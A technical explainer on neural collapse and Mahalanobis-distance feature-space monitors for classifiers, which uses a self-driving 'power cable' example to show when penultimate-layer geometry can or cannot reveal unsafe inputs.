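# Neural collapse and feature-space safety monitors: when penultimate-layer geometry separates safe from unsafe behavior

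## What does a monitor see at the penultimate layer?

A neural network that classifies images first turns each image into a list of numbers, then uses that list to pick a class. A feature-space monitor is a second rule that turns the same numbers into an alarm score without changing the network's answer. Engineers want such monitors where a confident mistake has serious consequences, such as in driving, medical imaging or industrial inspection, and researchers have also tried them on language models. Many monitors are based on the assumption that each class forms a compact cloud of points and that anything unusual falls outside the clouds. How well this assumption holds depends on what training does to the clouds. Since 2020, researchers have found considerable evidence that long training squeezes each cloud towards a single point, a pattern called neural collapse. An unfamiliar input is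 easy to notice if it lands outside a tight cloud, but may be impossible to notice if it lands inside one.

### The classifier and its monitor

The network assigns each input $x$ to one of $C$ classes. All its layers except the last compute a vector $h(x)$ of $p$ numbers. This vector is the output of the penultimate layer and is called the input's feature at that layer. The last layer is linear and computes $Wh(x)+b$, which gives one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the largest score.

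A car's camera system might label each frame "clear road" or "blocked road" and let the car drive on after "clear road". Suppose a power cable lies across the lane, the training data had nothing like it, and the network labels the frame "clear road" with high confidence. A monitor would compute a score $s(h(x))$ from the frame's penultimate-layer feature $h(x)$ and raise an alarm if the score passed a threshold. The car might then slow down or hand over to the driver. A typical score is the distance from $h(x)$ to the nearest class, with a Gaussian fitted to each class.

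A monitor that reads $h(x)$ can add information even though the classifier uses the same vector, because the last layer uses very little of it. Let $w_c$ be the row of $W$ for class $c$. If $h(x)$ moves in a direction perpendicular to every difference $w_c-w_{c'}$, all the class scores change by the same amount, so the predicted probabilities stay the same. The differences span at most $C-1$ directions. The wide residual network in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) has 640 features at this layer. With a linear layer on top for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, at most nine directions would affect the decision and at least 631 would not. The cable may well change $h(x)$ in the directions that the last layer ignores. But if the frame with the cable and a frame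 of empty road produce the same $h(x)$, every rule based only on $h(x)$ gives them the same score.

### Three tasks under one name

"Telling safe from unsafe" can mean at least three things, and a good result on one of them is weak evidence about the others.

A monitor may have to flag unfamiliar inputs, a task called out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. Its builders have only ordinary data and want an alarm whenever an input comes from another distribution, such as snowy roads when a car's training data covered only dry ones. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) describes the task as rejecting inputs to which the model cannot generalize. It also distinguishes inputs that may have nothing in common with the training data from inputs that share most of its features but add a new style. Unfamiliar inputs are not always dangerous; for example,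 fresh lane paint in an odd colour is harmless.

Recognizing a labelled unsafe class is a different task. Suppose the manufacturer has labelled a few thousand photos of cables on roads. It can then train the monitor directly to tell cables from empty road, which makes the monitor in effect another classifier on top of $h(x)$. If this works, it shows that the features carry that distinction, but it shows rather little about whether the monitor would detect a hazard that nobody has photographed.

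The unlabeled cable in the original story is an in-class anomaly, meaning an input that the network places in a known, accepted class although it differs from that class's training data in a way that matters for safety. It is also literally out-of-distribution (OOD), but OOD benchmarks often take their unfamiliar inputs from an entirely different dataset, such as photographs of house numbers (SVHN) for a network trained on CIFAR-10. House numbers differ from CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles in nearly every respect, while the cable frame differs from an ordinary "clear road" frame in a few hundred pixels, and training has pushed the network to treat all "clear road" frames alike.

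### The shape of the features after long training

Three matrices describe how features spread. Let $h_{i,c}$ be the feature of the $i$-th training example of class $c$, $\mu_c$ the mean feature of that class, and $\mu_G$ the mean over all examples, with equally many examples in each class. Then, with Ave for the average,

$$\Sigma_W=\mathrm{Ave}_{i,c}\,(h_{i,c}-\mu_c)(h_{i,c}-\mu_c)^\top,\qquad \Sigma_B=\mathrm{Ave}_{c}\,(\mu_c-\mu_G)(\mu_c-\mu_G)^\top,$$

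$$\Sigma_T=\mathrm{Ave}_{i,c}\,(h_{i,c}-\mu_G)(h_{i,c}-\mu_G)^\top=\Sigma_W+\Sigma_B.$$

The within-class covariance $\Sigma_W$ measures how features spread around their own class mean. The between-class covariance $\Sigma_B$ measures how the class means spread around the global mean, and the total covariance $\Sigma_T$ measures how all features spread around the global mean. The trace of each matrix, the sum of its diagonal entries, is the corresponding variance summed over all feature dimensions.

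In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) tracked these quantities as networks continued training after reaching zero error on the training set. They reported four tendencies, which later papers cite by number.

- NC1, variability collapse: $\Sigma_W\to 0$. Features of a class converge to the class mean.
- NC2, even spacing: the lengths $\|\mu_c-\mu_G\|$ become equal, and the cosine of the angle between any two centred class means tends to $-1/(C-1)$. This arrangement, a simplex equiangular tight frame, is the most spread-out one possible for $C$ vectors of equal length and equal angles.
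- NC3, self-duality: $W^\top/\|W\|_F-M/\|M\|_F\to 0$, where the columns of $M$ are the centred class means and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The last layer's weights line up with the class means.
- NC4, nearest class centre: $\arg\max_c\,(\langle w_c,h\rangle+b_c)\to\arg\min_c\|h-\mu_c\|$. The network's answer becomes the class whose mean is closest.

NC2's even spacing places two classes at opposite points. With ten classes, the angle between any two centered class means is about 96 degrees (cosine $-1/9$).

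The experiments covered seven image datasets, from MNIST's handwritten digits to a thousand-class subset of ImageNet, and three families of network (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet). Papyan and colleagues trained 480 models because they tried 10 or 25 learning rates for each pairing of dataset and network and kept the one with the best final test error. Training ran for 300 or 350 epochs (passes through the data) without data augmentation (the random crops and flips that practitioners commonly add). All four tendencies appeared across the 21 pairings, and the within-class spread kept shrinking well after the training error had reached zero. The comparison for NC4 used test images, and the disagreement between the network and the nearest-mean rule also moved towards zero.

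Papyan and colleagues also argued that the collapsed geometry improves generalization and robustness. Their table supports a modest version of this claim. Between the first epoch with zero training error and the last epoch, test accuracy rose in 18 of the 21 pairings of network and dataset. It fell for DenseNet on CIFAR-100 and for both ResNet and DenseNet on ImageNet. The median change was about 0.35 percentage points. These benefits are for classification and don't establish whether a monitor also benefits.

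### Why the training loss favours collapse

A simplified model explains why training should move in this direction. In the unconstrained features model, the optimizer chooses the feature of every training example freely, as if the earlier layers could produce any vector for any image. It minimizes

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,c}\mathcal{L}(Wh_{i,c}+b,\,y_c)+\frac{\lambda_W}{2}\|W\|_F^2+\frac{\lambda_H}{2}\sum_{i,c}\|h_{i,c}\|^2+\frac{\lambda_b}{2}\|b\|^2,$$

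where $N$ is the number of examples, $\mathcal{L}$ the loss, $y_c$ the label, and the $\lambda$ terms penalize large values. Now hold $W$ and $b$ fixed. Every "clear road" frame poses exactly the same problem, namely to find the $h$ with the smallest loss plus penalty. For cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, that sum is strictly convex in $h$ and so has a single minimum. All the "clear road" features therefore go to the same point, which is NC1.

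The even spacing arises because the loss doesn't depend on which wrong class gets which score. *Are All Losses Created Equal* (Zhou, You and colleagues, 2022) bounds the cross-entropy from below by a function of $\sum_{j\neq k}(z_j-z_k)$, where $z_k$ is the score of the correct class and $z_j$ the score of a wrong one. The loss reaches the bound only when all the wrong classes get equal scores, which pushes the solution towards symmetry. The paper proves that collapse is the only global minimum in this model for cross-entropy and for two popular variants, focal loss and label smoothing. A similar result holds for squared error. *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* (Tirer, Huang and Niles-Weed, 2023) starts from a theorem that the features of each class coincide and the class means are perpendicular and of equal length, provided $\sqrt{\lambda_H\lambda_W}\le 1$. With heavier penalties,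 everything shrinks to zero.

The weak point is the assumption that features can vary freely. A real network computes all its features with one set of weights, and its last layers can rearrange the outputs of earlier layers only in limited ways. Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*, close part of this gap. They prove that the best solutions of sufficiently deep residual networks and transformers, trained end to end with a penalty on the weights, are approximately collapsed, and that the distance from exact collapse shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the depth. Depth helps because a residual network can split a large movement of a feature into many small steps. Reaching a factor $e^a$ in $L$ steps takes a weight of about $a/L$ per step, so the summed squared weights, $a^2/L$, approach zero as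 $L$ grows. For blocks with two linear layers, the result needs a penalty that weakens with depth. The proof also assumes that identical inputs always carry the same label. This is reasonable for a classifier of harmful content but not for language model pretraining, where the same text can continue in many ways and Súkeník and colleagues do not expect neural collapse in general.

All of these theorems concern training examples, so they describe where the optimizer puts the "clear road" frames it has, but not where the frame with the cable will fall in feature space.

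### How far real networks collapse

Exact collapse is an idealization. Tirer and colleagues point out that the measured spread in published experiments typically stops falling somewhere above zero, at a value that depends on the dataset, architecture and training settings. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) revisits the 2020 measurements and finds a within-class to between-class ratio of around $10^{-4}$ on MNIST but above 1 on ImageNet. It adds that strong data augmentation works against collapse by adding variation within each class. In *Neural Collapse Dynamics*, Rupa (2026) trained networks with cross-entropy alone for 600 epochs, and the ratio stalled above 0.076 although training accuracy had reached 100% by epoch 10. Switching to squared error after 200 epochs lowered the ratio further.

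Ordinary training runs may not get even that far. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) tracked a ResNet-50 on two image datasets and BERT, a language model from 2018, on two text datasets, training each for the standard number of steps for its benchmark. The spread dropped in the first few epochs and then stayed roughly level, with no strong evidence of collapse on any of the four datasets. Engineers therefore have to measure a deployed network to know whether it has collapsed.

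The choice of measure turns out to matter a good deal for monitoring. Papyan and colleagues used $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_W\Sigma_B^{\dagger})/C$, where $\Sigma_B^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse: it inverts $\Sigma_B$ along the directions in which class means differ and is zero in all others. This suits the study of classification errors. It also means that within-class spread perpendicular to the class means does not count at all, and that is precisely where a hazard could differ from its class without changing the network's answer. Many later papers use $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_W)/\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_B)$, which counts every direction. Jimenez and Katzfuss (2025), in *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks*, divide by the total instead:

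$$t=\frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_W)}{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_T)}.$$

The trace ratio $t$ runs from 0, where every class is a single point, to 1, where the class means coincide. Under one standard, a layer is collapsed when $t$ is below 0.2, which corresponds to a within-to-between ratio below 0.25. Rupa requires a within-to-between ratio below 0.01 for the most common activation function. A network that uses this function and has a ratio of 0.08 meets the first standard, but its ratio is eight times Rupa's limit.

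A single number also averages over all examples, so it can hide a rare one. Suppose the two road classes are equally common and one "clear road" frame in a thousand contains the cable. Suppose also that the cable frames lie at a distance $D$ from the rest of "clear road", as far as "blocked road" does, and that all other frames within each class have identical features. The cable frames add about $0.0005D^2$ to the trace of $\Sigma_W$, while the trace of $\Sigma_B$ is about $0.25D^2$. The trace ratio is then 0.002, a hundredth of the cutoff, yet a monitor could easily detect the cable. Conversely, a high ratio may reflect only shadows and weather. Some evidence suggests that structure survives within classes even as the usual measure falls. In fully connected networks trained on four small image datasets, *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) found that the pseudoinverse version of NC1 dropped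 by two to three orders of magnitude while a topological measure of within-class variability rose.

Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, distinguish collapse on the training set from two kinds of collapse on test data. In the strong form, every new image lands on the point of its correct class. This cannot hold in general, because a network trained on ten images would then yield the best possible classifier. In the weak form, each new image lands on one of the class points, whether or not it is the correct one. They trained several architectures on five image datasets until the training loss was close to zero, and the test features did not shrink to a negligible spread in any setting. Going from 12,500 to 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images reduced the spread of test features but increased that of training features.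 They conclude that collapse is "primarily an optimization phenomenon".

In *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck Through Neural Collapse Emergence*, Sakamoto and Sato (2025) derive a theoretical bound on the gap between within-class variance on the training set and over the whole population, after rescaling features by their largest possible length. The bound depends on the size of the network's weights, and a small training variance guarantees a small population variance only when the bound is tight. If a monitor's builders estimate the spread of "clear road" from collapsed training features, ordinary new frames will look too far from the mean and a threshold from the training set will produce false alarms, so they need to set the threshold on held-out data.

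### Feature collapse

A similar name covers a different problem. Feature collapse is the mapping of meaningfully different inputs to the same or nearly the same feature. One way to rule it out is to require, for some constants $L_1,L_2>0$,

$$L_1\,d(x_1,x_2)\le\|h(x_1)-h(x_2)\|\le L_2\,d(x_1,x_2),$$

where $d$ measures how much two inputs differ in meaning. The left-hand inequality keeps different inputs apart. The right-hand one keeps similar inputs close together, which helps the network to generalize.

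Neural collapse concerns labelled training data within each class, while feature collapse concerns pairs of inputs regardless of their labels. Exact neural collapse would force feature collapse among the training frames of "clear road", since distinct frames would share one point, but it would not determine whether the cable maps to that point too. If the collapse extended to new images, the features would lose a great deal of information. In an example from Hui and colleagues, a network trained only to separate animals from objects would no longer distinguish a cat from a horse. Conversely, an unfamiliar image can map to the same place as members of a class even when that class is widely spread. Van Amersfoort and colleagues show this in a small example with two classes of points in the plane, where an unconstrained network flattens the whole plane to a line and places a point from an unrelated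 region among the members of a class.

Because of this difference, the trace ratio is only a proxy for feature collapse, and Jimenez and Katzfuss explicitly use it as one. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) offers a more direct check. If an unfamiliar input has the same feature as an ordinary one, it also has the same distance to every class mean, and therefore the same density under the fitted Gaussians. So if the densities of ordinary and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap, none of the unfamiliar inputs in the test has collapsed onto an ordinary one. Overlap does not prove collapse, because two quite different features can have equal density.

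### Scoring the monitor

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is one of the two main metrics in the experimental literature. It is the probability that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Van Amersfoort and colleagues report that a model with 93.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of only 0.498 at distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from images of house numbers. A model whose feature extractor was constrained along the lines of the inequality above reached 0.959. The two models also differed in architecture, so the constraint may not account for all of the improvement, but the first result shows that high accuracy does not guarantee that a monitor will work well.

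FPR@95 is the share of out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs that a monitor accepts at a fixed threshold, so lower is better. The usual OOD procedure, described in *MahaVar* (Kim and Yoon, 2026), sets that threshold so that the monitor accepts 95% of in-distribution validation inputs.

In OOD papers, a "false positive" is commonly an unfamiliar input that the monitor accepts as ordinary, because ordinary inputs are the positive class. In safety papers on language models, unsafe inputs are usually the positive class, so the term refers to a safe input that the monitor flags as unsafe.

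| Event | Usual name in OOD papers | Usual name in language-model safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor accepts an ordinary or safe input | true positive | true negative |
| Monitor flags an ordinary or safe input | false negative | false positive |
| Monitor accepts an unfamiliar or unsafe input | false positive | false negative |
| Monitor flags an unfamiliar or unsafe input | true negative | true positive |

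If a monitor accepts 95% of ordinary frames and 30% of unfamiliar ones, an OOD paper would report a false positive rate of 30%. A language-model paper would report a false positive rate of 5% and a detection rate of 70% for the same monitor. AUROC is the same under both conventions, provided the sign of the score is flipped when the labels are swapped.

AUROC and FPR@95 don't depend on how rare the hazard is, but rarity matters a great deal for a deployed system. If one frame in ten thousand contains a cable, a monitor that accepts 95% of ordinary frames raises about 500 false alarms for every frame that contains one.

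## How does a Gaussian discriminant monitor score an input?

The distance-based score in the power cable example comes from Gaussian discriminant analysis, a statistical method that fits one Gaussian to each class. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee et al., 2018) applied it to the features of trained image classifiers, and most later Gaussian monitors are variations on that approach. The same fitted Gaussians can be used to choose between classes or to measure whether any class fits the input. The choice between classes can look normal even when the input fits none of them well.

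### From stored features to an alarm

An engineer first runs the trained network on its training images and stores each penultimate-layer feature with the image's label. The label can also be the network's own prediction. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) computes its class statistics from an object detector's predictions, so an object that the detector misclassifies counts towards the wrong class.

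The engineer then computes the mean $\mu_c$ of each class and a covariance matrix. Lee and colleagues use one matrix for all classes, which equals the within-class covariance $\Sigma_W$ defined above when the classes are the same size. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* uses a separate matrix for each class. Separate matrices can describe the classes more accurately, but they need far more data. With 640 features, a covariance matrix has 205,120 distinct entries. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images for estimating a shared matrix, but only 5,000 per class for estimating separate ones.

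The score uses the inverse of this matrix, which does not exist if the features have no spread at all in some direction. Engineers therefore often regularize the matrix first, for example by adding a small number to each diagonal entry. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a feature $h$ to class $c$, and the alarm score, are then

$$D_c(h)=(h-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma_W^{-1}(h-\mu_c),\qquad s(h)=\min_c D_c(h).$$

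Many papers report $-s(h)$ instead, so that a high value means an ordinary input.

The last step is to set a threshold. If the features of each class were Gaussian, the squared distance of a class member to its own mean would follow a chi-squared distribution with $p$ degrees of freedom, which has mean $p$ and variance $2p$. For 640 features, the mean would be 640 and the standard deviation about 36, so a threshold of about 700 would accept 95% of ordinary inputs. Real features deviate from the Gaussian model, which is another reason to set the threshold on held-out data.

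The plain score detected unfamiliar images only moderately well. Lee and colleagues trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 and set the threshold to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 test images. The monitor then flagged 54.5% of house-number images. At the same acceptance rate, using the network's highest class probability as the score flagged 32.5%, and ODIN, a more elaborate method based on the same probabilities, flagged 86.6%. Lee and colleagues raised the monitor's result to 96.4% with two additions. They shifted each pixel slightly in the direction that brings the image closer to its nearest class, which widened the gap between familiar and unfamiliar images, and they combined the distances from many layers of the network.

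These additions have settings whose best values depend on tuning with the right unfamiliar images. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, the full method flagged 90.9% of images from LSUN, a collection of scene photographs, when Lee and colleagues tuned it on a sample that included LSUN images. When they tuned it on artificially perturbed images instead, it flagged 56.6%. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, measured this effect more generally. On CIFAR-100, they fitted a linear rule to the features using examples of unfamiliar images. Its AUROC was 0.945 on new images from the same unfamiliar dataset, but only 0.747 on a dataset not used in the fitting. A score with nothing to tune reached 0.808. The lower figures are more relevant to the cable, because a monitor can't be tuned on a hazard that nobody has photographed.

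### Comparing classes and measuring fit

With equally common classes, the fitted Gaussians give the class probabilities

$$P(c\mid h)=\frac{e^{-D_c(h)/2}}{\sum_{c'}e^{-D_{c'}(h)/2}}.$$

The logarithm of the odds between two classes is half the difference of their squared distances. The term $h^\top\Sigma_W^{-1}h$ appears in both distances and cancels, which leaves a linear function of $h$ called the discriminant. The discriminant depends only on how much better one class fits than the other, so it can give a confident answer even when the input fits both classes very poorly.

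The density measures fit directly. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *How is BERT surprised?*, fitted Gaussians to the internal features of language models and write out the relation between density and distance. In the notation used here,

$$-\log p(h\mid c)=\tfrac12 D_c(h)+\tfrac12\log|\Sigma|+\tfrac p2\log 2\pi.$$

When all classes share one covariance, the last two terms are the same for every class and every input, so ranking inputs by smallest distance is the same as ranking them by highest class density. With separate covariances, the middle term matters. For example, a feature might have mean 0 and variance 1 in one class, and mean 10 and variance 25 in another. The value 2 then has squared distance 4 to the first class and 2.56 to the second, so it is closer to the second. But its density is higher under the first class, because the second spreads its probability over a much wider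 range. A monitor with separate covariances that leaves out the middle term will therefore score almost any input as close to a very diffuse class.

Lee and colleagues justify the Gaussian model by noting that the class probabilities above have the same form as the softmax, the formula a neural classifier uses to turn its class scores into probabilities. They suggest that the features of such a classifier might therefore be Gaussian as well. This inference is weak, because a wide range of other feature distributions lead to the same form. Suppose the features of class $c$ have density $g(h)\,e^{w_c^\top h}/Z_c$, where $g$ is a function that all classes share and $Z_c$ makes the total probability one. By Bayes' rule $g$ cancels, and the class probabilities are again a softmax of linear scores. The softmax form therefore places no constraint on $g$, but a density score depends on $g$.

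The supporting experiment has the same limitation. Assigning each test image to its nearest class by Mahalanobis distance gave about the same accuracy as the softmax on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the house-number dataset. This is good evidence that the Gaussians compare classes well, but a classifier's accuracy depends very little on whether the fitted densities are right in the directions the classifier ignores.

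### Dividing by the variance in each direction

Let $v_1,\dots,v_p$ be the eigenvectors of $\Sigma_W$, which are perpendicular directions in which the within-class spread is uncorrelated, and let $\lambda_i$ be the variance along $v_i$. The squared distance is then a simple sum:

$$D_c(h)=\sum_{i=1}^{p}\frac{\big(v_i^\top(h-\mu_c)\big)^2}{\lambda_i}.$$

The monitor divides each squared deviation by the variance in that direction, so a small deviation can dominate the score if it lies in a direction where the class varies little.

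Suppose a network has only two features. "Clear road" has mean $(0,0)$, "blocked road" has mean $(6,0)$, and the two are equally common. Within each class the first feature has variance 1 and the second has variance 0.04. The frame with the cable lands at $(0.5,1)$. Its squared distances to the two classes are

$$\frac{0.5^2}{1}+\frac{1^2}{0.04}=25.25\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{5.5^2}{1}+\frac{1^2}{0.04}=55.25.$$

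With two features, a threshold of about 6 would accept 95% of ordinary frames, and only about three in a million would lie as far out as 25.25, so the monitor flags the cable. The second feature doesn't affect the discriminant, because it adds 25 to both distances. The distances differ by 30, which gives log-odds of 15, so the Gaussian classifier labels the frame "clear road" with a probability of about 0.9999997.

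A monitor that used straight-line distance would miss this frame. The frame's squared distance to the "clear road" mean is 1.25, and about 27% of normal "clear road" frames lie further away, mostly because of harmless variation in the first feature.

Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, found something similar in a real network. They used a ResNet with 512 features, trained on CIFAR-10, and ordered the directions in feature space by how much the training features varied along them. A simple classifier that used only the first nine directions was 94.1% accurate, as good as one that used all 512. With only the other 503, it was 20.5% accurate, where chance is 10%. Yet those 503 directions detected house numbers with an AUROC of 0.939, even with a single Gaussian for all classes together. The full distance to the nearest class gave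 the same AUROC, while a class-based distance limited to its own nine directions of largest variance reached only 0.881. Kamoi and Kobayashi conclude that the method succeeds mostly by using information that the classifier does not need, which is not the reason Lee and colleagues had in mind.

### The relative distance

However, summing over hundreds of directions can hide a large deviation in one of them. Suppose the cable frame is in a space with 640 features and again deviates by five standard deviations in one direction. This adds 25 to the score, which is typically 640 for ordinary frames, with a standard deviation of 36. With the threshold at 700, the monitor would flag only about 17% of frames with this deviation, compared with 5% of ordinary frames.

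*A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) addresses this kind of dilution. Its main test case was a network trained on CIFAR-100 and given images from CIFAR-10, which has different classes but similar-looking photographs. In the 120 directions with the largest variance, the unfamiliar images were clearly further from the class means than familiar ones. The remaining directions made up a large part of the total distance, but in them the two groups had similar distances. The total distance separated the groups with an AUROC of only about 0.75.

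Their remedy is to subtract the distance to one Gaussian fitted to all the data without regard to class:

$$R_c(h)=D_c(h)-D_0(h),\qquad D_0(h)=(h-\mu_G)^\top\Sigma_T^{-1}(h-\mu_G).$$

The alarm score is $\min_c R_c(h)$. Up to a constant, $R_c$ is minus twice the logarithm of the ratio of $h$'s density under class $c$ to its density under the background Gaussian. Ren and colleagues conjecture that the top 120 directions carry meaning that distinguishes the classes, while the others carry features common to familiar and unfamiliar images. In those other directions, the class Gaussians and the background Gaussian are nearly the same, so the subtraction removes the common features.

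A simulation in 1,024 dimensions illustrates the argument. Two classes differ only in the first coordinate, with means $-1$ and $1$ and a standard deviation of 0.25, and the anomalies have first coordinates around $-3$ and $3$. The plain distance gave an AUROC of 0.83, and the relative distance gave 1. The 0.83 follows almost directly from the chi-squared distribution. An anomaly lies eight standard deviations from the mean of its nearest class, which adds 64 to the squared distance, but the other coordinates give the squared distance a standard deviation of about 45 across inputs.

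The gains on real data were largest for networks that nobody had fine-tuned on the task, that is, trained further on its labelled examples.

| Network and test | AUROC, plain distance | AUROC, relative distance |
|---|---|---|
| Image network trained from scratch, CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | 0.749 | 0.810 |
| Network trained from scratch on bacterial DNA, known against new bacteria | 0.531 | 0.690 |
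| BERT before fine-tuning, requests to a dialogue system | 0.755 | 0.920 |
| BERT after fine-tuning, the same requests | 0.979 | 0.976 |
| Vision transformer after fine-tuning, CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | 0.944 | 0.931 |

On the DNA task, the plain distance also got worse as training went on. Its AUROC fell from 0.662 at 88.6% training accuracy to 0.531 at 99.96%. The relative distance improved over the same period and then levelled off.

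### What the subtraction removes

In the two-feature example, the global mean is $(3,0)$. The class means lie 3 to either side of it along the first feature, so the between-class variance is 9 in the first feature and 0 in the second, and the total variances are 10 and 0.04. With these values, we can compare the relative distances of the frame with the cable, at $(0.5,1)$, and an ordinary "clear road" frame, at $(0.5,0.2)$.

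| Frame | $D$ to "clear road" | $D_0$ to all data | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cable, $(0.5,1)$ | $0.25+25=25.25$ | $0.625+25=25.625$ | $-0.375$ |
| Ordinary, $(0.5,0.2)$ | $0.25+1=1.25$ | $0.625+1=1.625$ | $-0.375$ |

The two scores are identical, and would stay identical even if the cable moved the second feature by a thousand, so no threshold on the relative score can separate these frames.

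This is a general property, which a short derivation shows. Assume that $\Sigma_W$ is invertible and that $\Sigma_T=\Sigma_W+\Sigma_B$. First rescale the features so that the within-class covariance becomes the identity matrix $I$, by setting

$$z=\Sigma_W^{-1/2}(h-\mu_G),\qquad m_c=\Sigma_W^{-1/2}(\mu_c-\mu_G).$$

The between-class covariance of the rescaled features is $B=\mathrm{Ave}_c\,m_cm_c^\top$, and their total covariance is $I+B$. Let $S$ be the space that the vectors $m_c$ span, which has at most $C-1$ dimensions, and split $z$ into a part $z_S$ inside $S$ and a part $z_\perp$ perpendicular to it. Since every $m_c$ lies in $S$,

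$$D_c=\|z_S-m_c\|^2+\|z_\perp\|^2.$$

The matrix $B$ maps $z_\perp$ to zero, so $I+B$ leaves $z_\perp$ unchanged, and

$$D_0=z_S^\top(I+B)^{-1}z_S+\|z_\perp\|^2.$$

The last term is the same in both lines. It cancels exactly, leaving

$$R_c=\|z_S-m_c\|^2-z_S^\top(I+B)^{-1}z_S.$$

The relative score therefore depends only on the discriminant coordinates, $z_S$. These coordinates and the log-odds between every pair of classes determine each other, so two inputs with the same class probabilities under the Gaussian classifier have the same relative score. The covariance formulas in Ren and colleagues' paper automatically satisfy the assumption $\Sigma_T=\Sigma_W+\Sigma_B$. Adding the same small number to the diagonals of $\Sigma_T$ and $\Sigma_W$ preserves this dependence on $z_S$ alone, but regularizing them by different amounts would make the score depend slightly on $z_\perp$.

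The relative score still measures more than the classifier's confidence. A feature at $(-6,0)$ in the example lies far beyond "clear road" on the side away from "blocked road". The Gaussian classifier assigns "clear road" an even higher probability than before, yet the relative score is $36-8.1=27.9$ and the monitor would flag the feature. The simulation by Ren and colleagues tests this kind of anomaly. If the anomalies instead had an ordinary first coordinate and were shifted eight standard deviations along the second, the plain distance would still have an AUROC of about 0.83, but the relative distance would do no better than chance.

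The derivation supports Ren and colleagues' account of what the subtraction does, but whether the subtraction helps depends on where the anomalies differ from ordinary inputs. Their conjecture that familiar and unfamiliar images share the remaining features fits CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10, where a single Gaussian for all classes had an AUROC of only 0.529. It doesn't fit Kamoi and Kobayashi's house numbers, which a single Gaussian detected as well as the full method did. An in-class anomaly such as the cable may well resemble the house numbers in this respect, because the network has already placed it confidently in an accepted class.

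The relative score can also depend on fewer dimensions when there are fewer classes. With 640 features and ten classes, at least 631 dimensions have no effect on it, and with two classes, such as "safe" and "unsafe", only one dimension affects it. With 768 features and the thousand classes of ImageNet, every direction may affect the score, but some affect it only slightly. If the between-class variance along a direction is $b$ times the within-class variance, the subtraction keeps a fraction $b/(1+b)$ of the squared deviation there. That is 90% for the first feature in the road example, where $b=9$, and about 9% where $b=0.1$.

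*A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2026) compared the two distances on many pretrained vision networks, with ImageNet as the familiar data. The relative distance did better in most settings, again with the largest gains for networks not fine-tuned on ImageNet. The paper also recomputed the scores using only some of the directions. One vision transformer reached its lowest FPR@95 mainly with the directions of smallest variance, while other networks needed only a few directions of large variance.

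A monitor can also keep both parts and weight them separately. *WDiscOOD* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) splits the rescaled features much as in the derivation. It measures the distance to the nearest class centre in the discriminant part and the distance to the centre of all the data in the remainder, then adds the two with an adjustable weight. On ImageNet, the remainder detected unfamiliar images better than other subspace methods and some scores based on the classifier's output. For the cable at $(0.5,1)$, the remainder contains the whole anomaly. Somebody has to choose the weight, which Chen and colleagues set to 5 for one network and 1 for another.

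*A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection* (Linderman, Chen and Linderman, 2025) gives a different justification for the relative score. It uses a statistical model in which a new input may belong to a known class or an unseen one, and proves that the relative score closely tracks the log-odds that the class is known. The proof requires large classes and a within-class spread that is small compared with the total spread in every direction. When there are at least as many features as classes, some directions have no between-class variance, so the two spreads are equal there and the second requirement fails. That requirement is plausible for a network with 768 features and a thousand classes, but the proof does not justify using the relative score on a network with 640 features and ten classes.

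### When the fitted Gaussians are wrong

All of these scores assume that each class is roughly Gaussian. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) tested this assumption on networks trained for ImageNet. SwinV2-B, a transformer with 87.1% accuracy, accepted 58.2% of unfamiliar images at the usual 95% threshold, while another transformer with 84.5% accuracy accepted 31.3%. If a class has a Gaussian distribution in 1,024 dimensions, the lengths of its feature vectors should hardly vary. In SwinV2-B they varied widely, both within and between classes, and the deviations from the class means included many more extreme values than a Gaussian would produce. The second network came close to the Gaussian pattern.

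Because of this failure, short feature vectors in SwinV2-B tended to look ordinary and long ones unusual, whether or not the image was familiar. A plain black picture activates the network weakly and produces a short feature vector, so a monitor can miss it even though any person would find it odd. Rescaling all feature vectors to the same length reduces the problem.

The assumption of a shared covariance can fail separately. Müller and Hein also measured how far each class's variance departs from the shared estimate, averaging the squared relative difference over random directions. The average was 0.26 for SwinV2-B and 0.05 for the better-behaved network, or typical differences of about 51% and 22%. Estimated covariances would differ somewhat between classes by chance even if the true covariances were equal. To check for this, Linderman and colleagues used a vision transformer's features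 to compare the covariances of all thousand ImageNet classes with simulated ones that differed only through sampling error. The differences among the real covariances were systematically larger.

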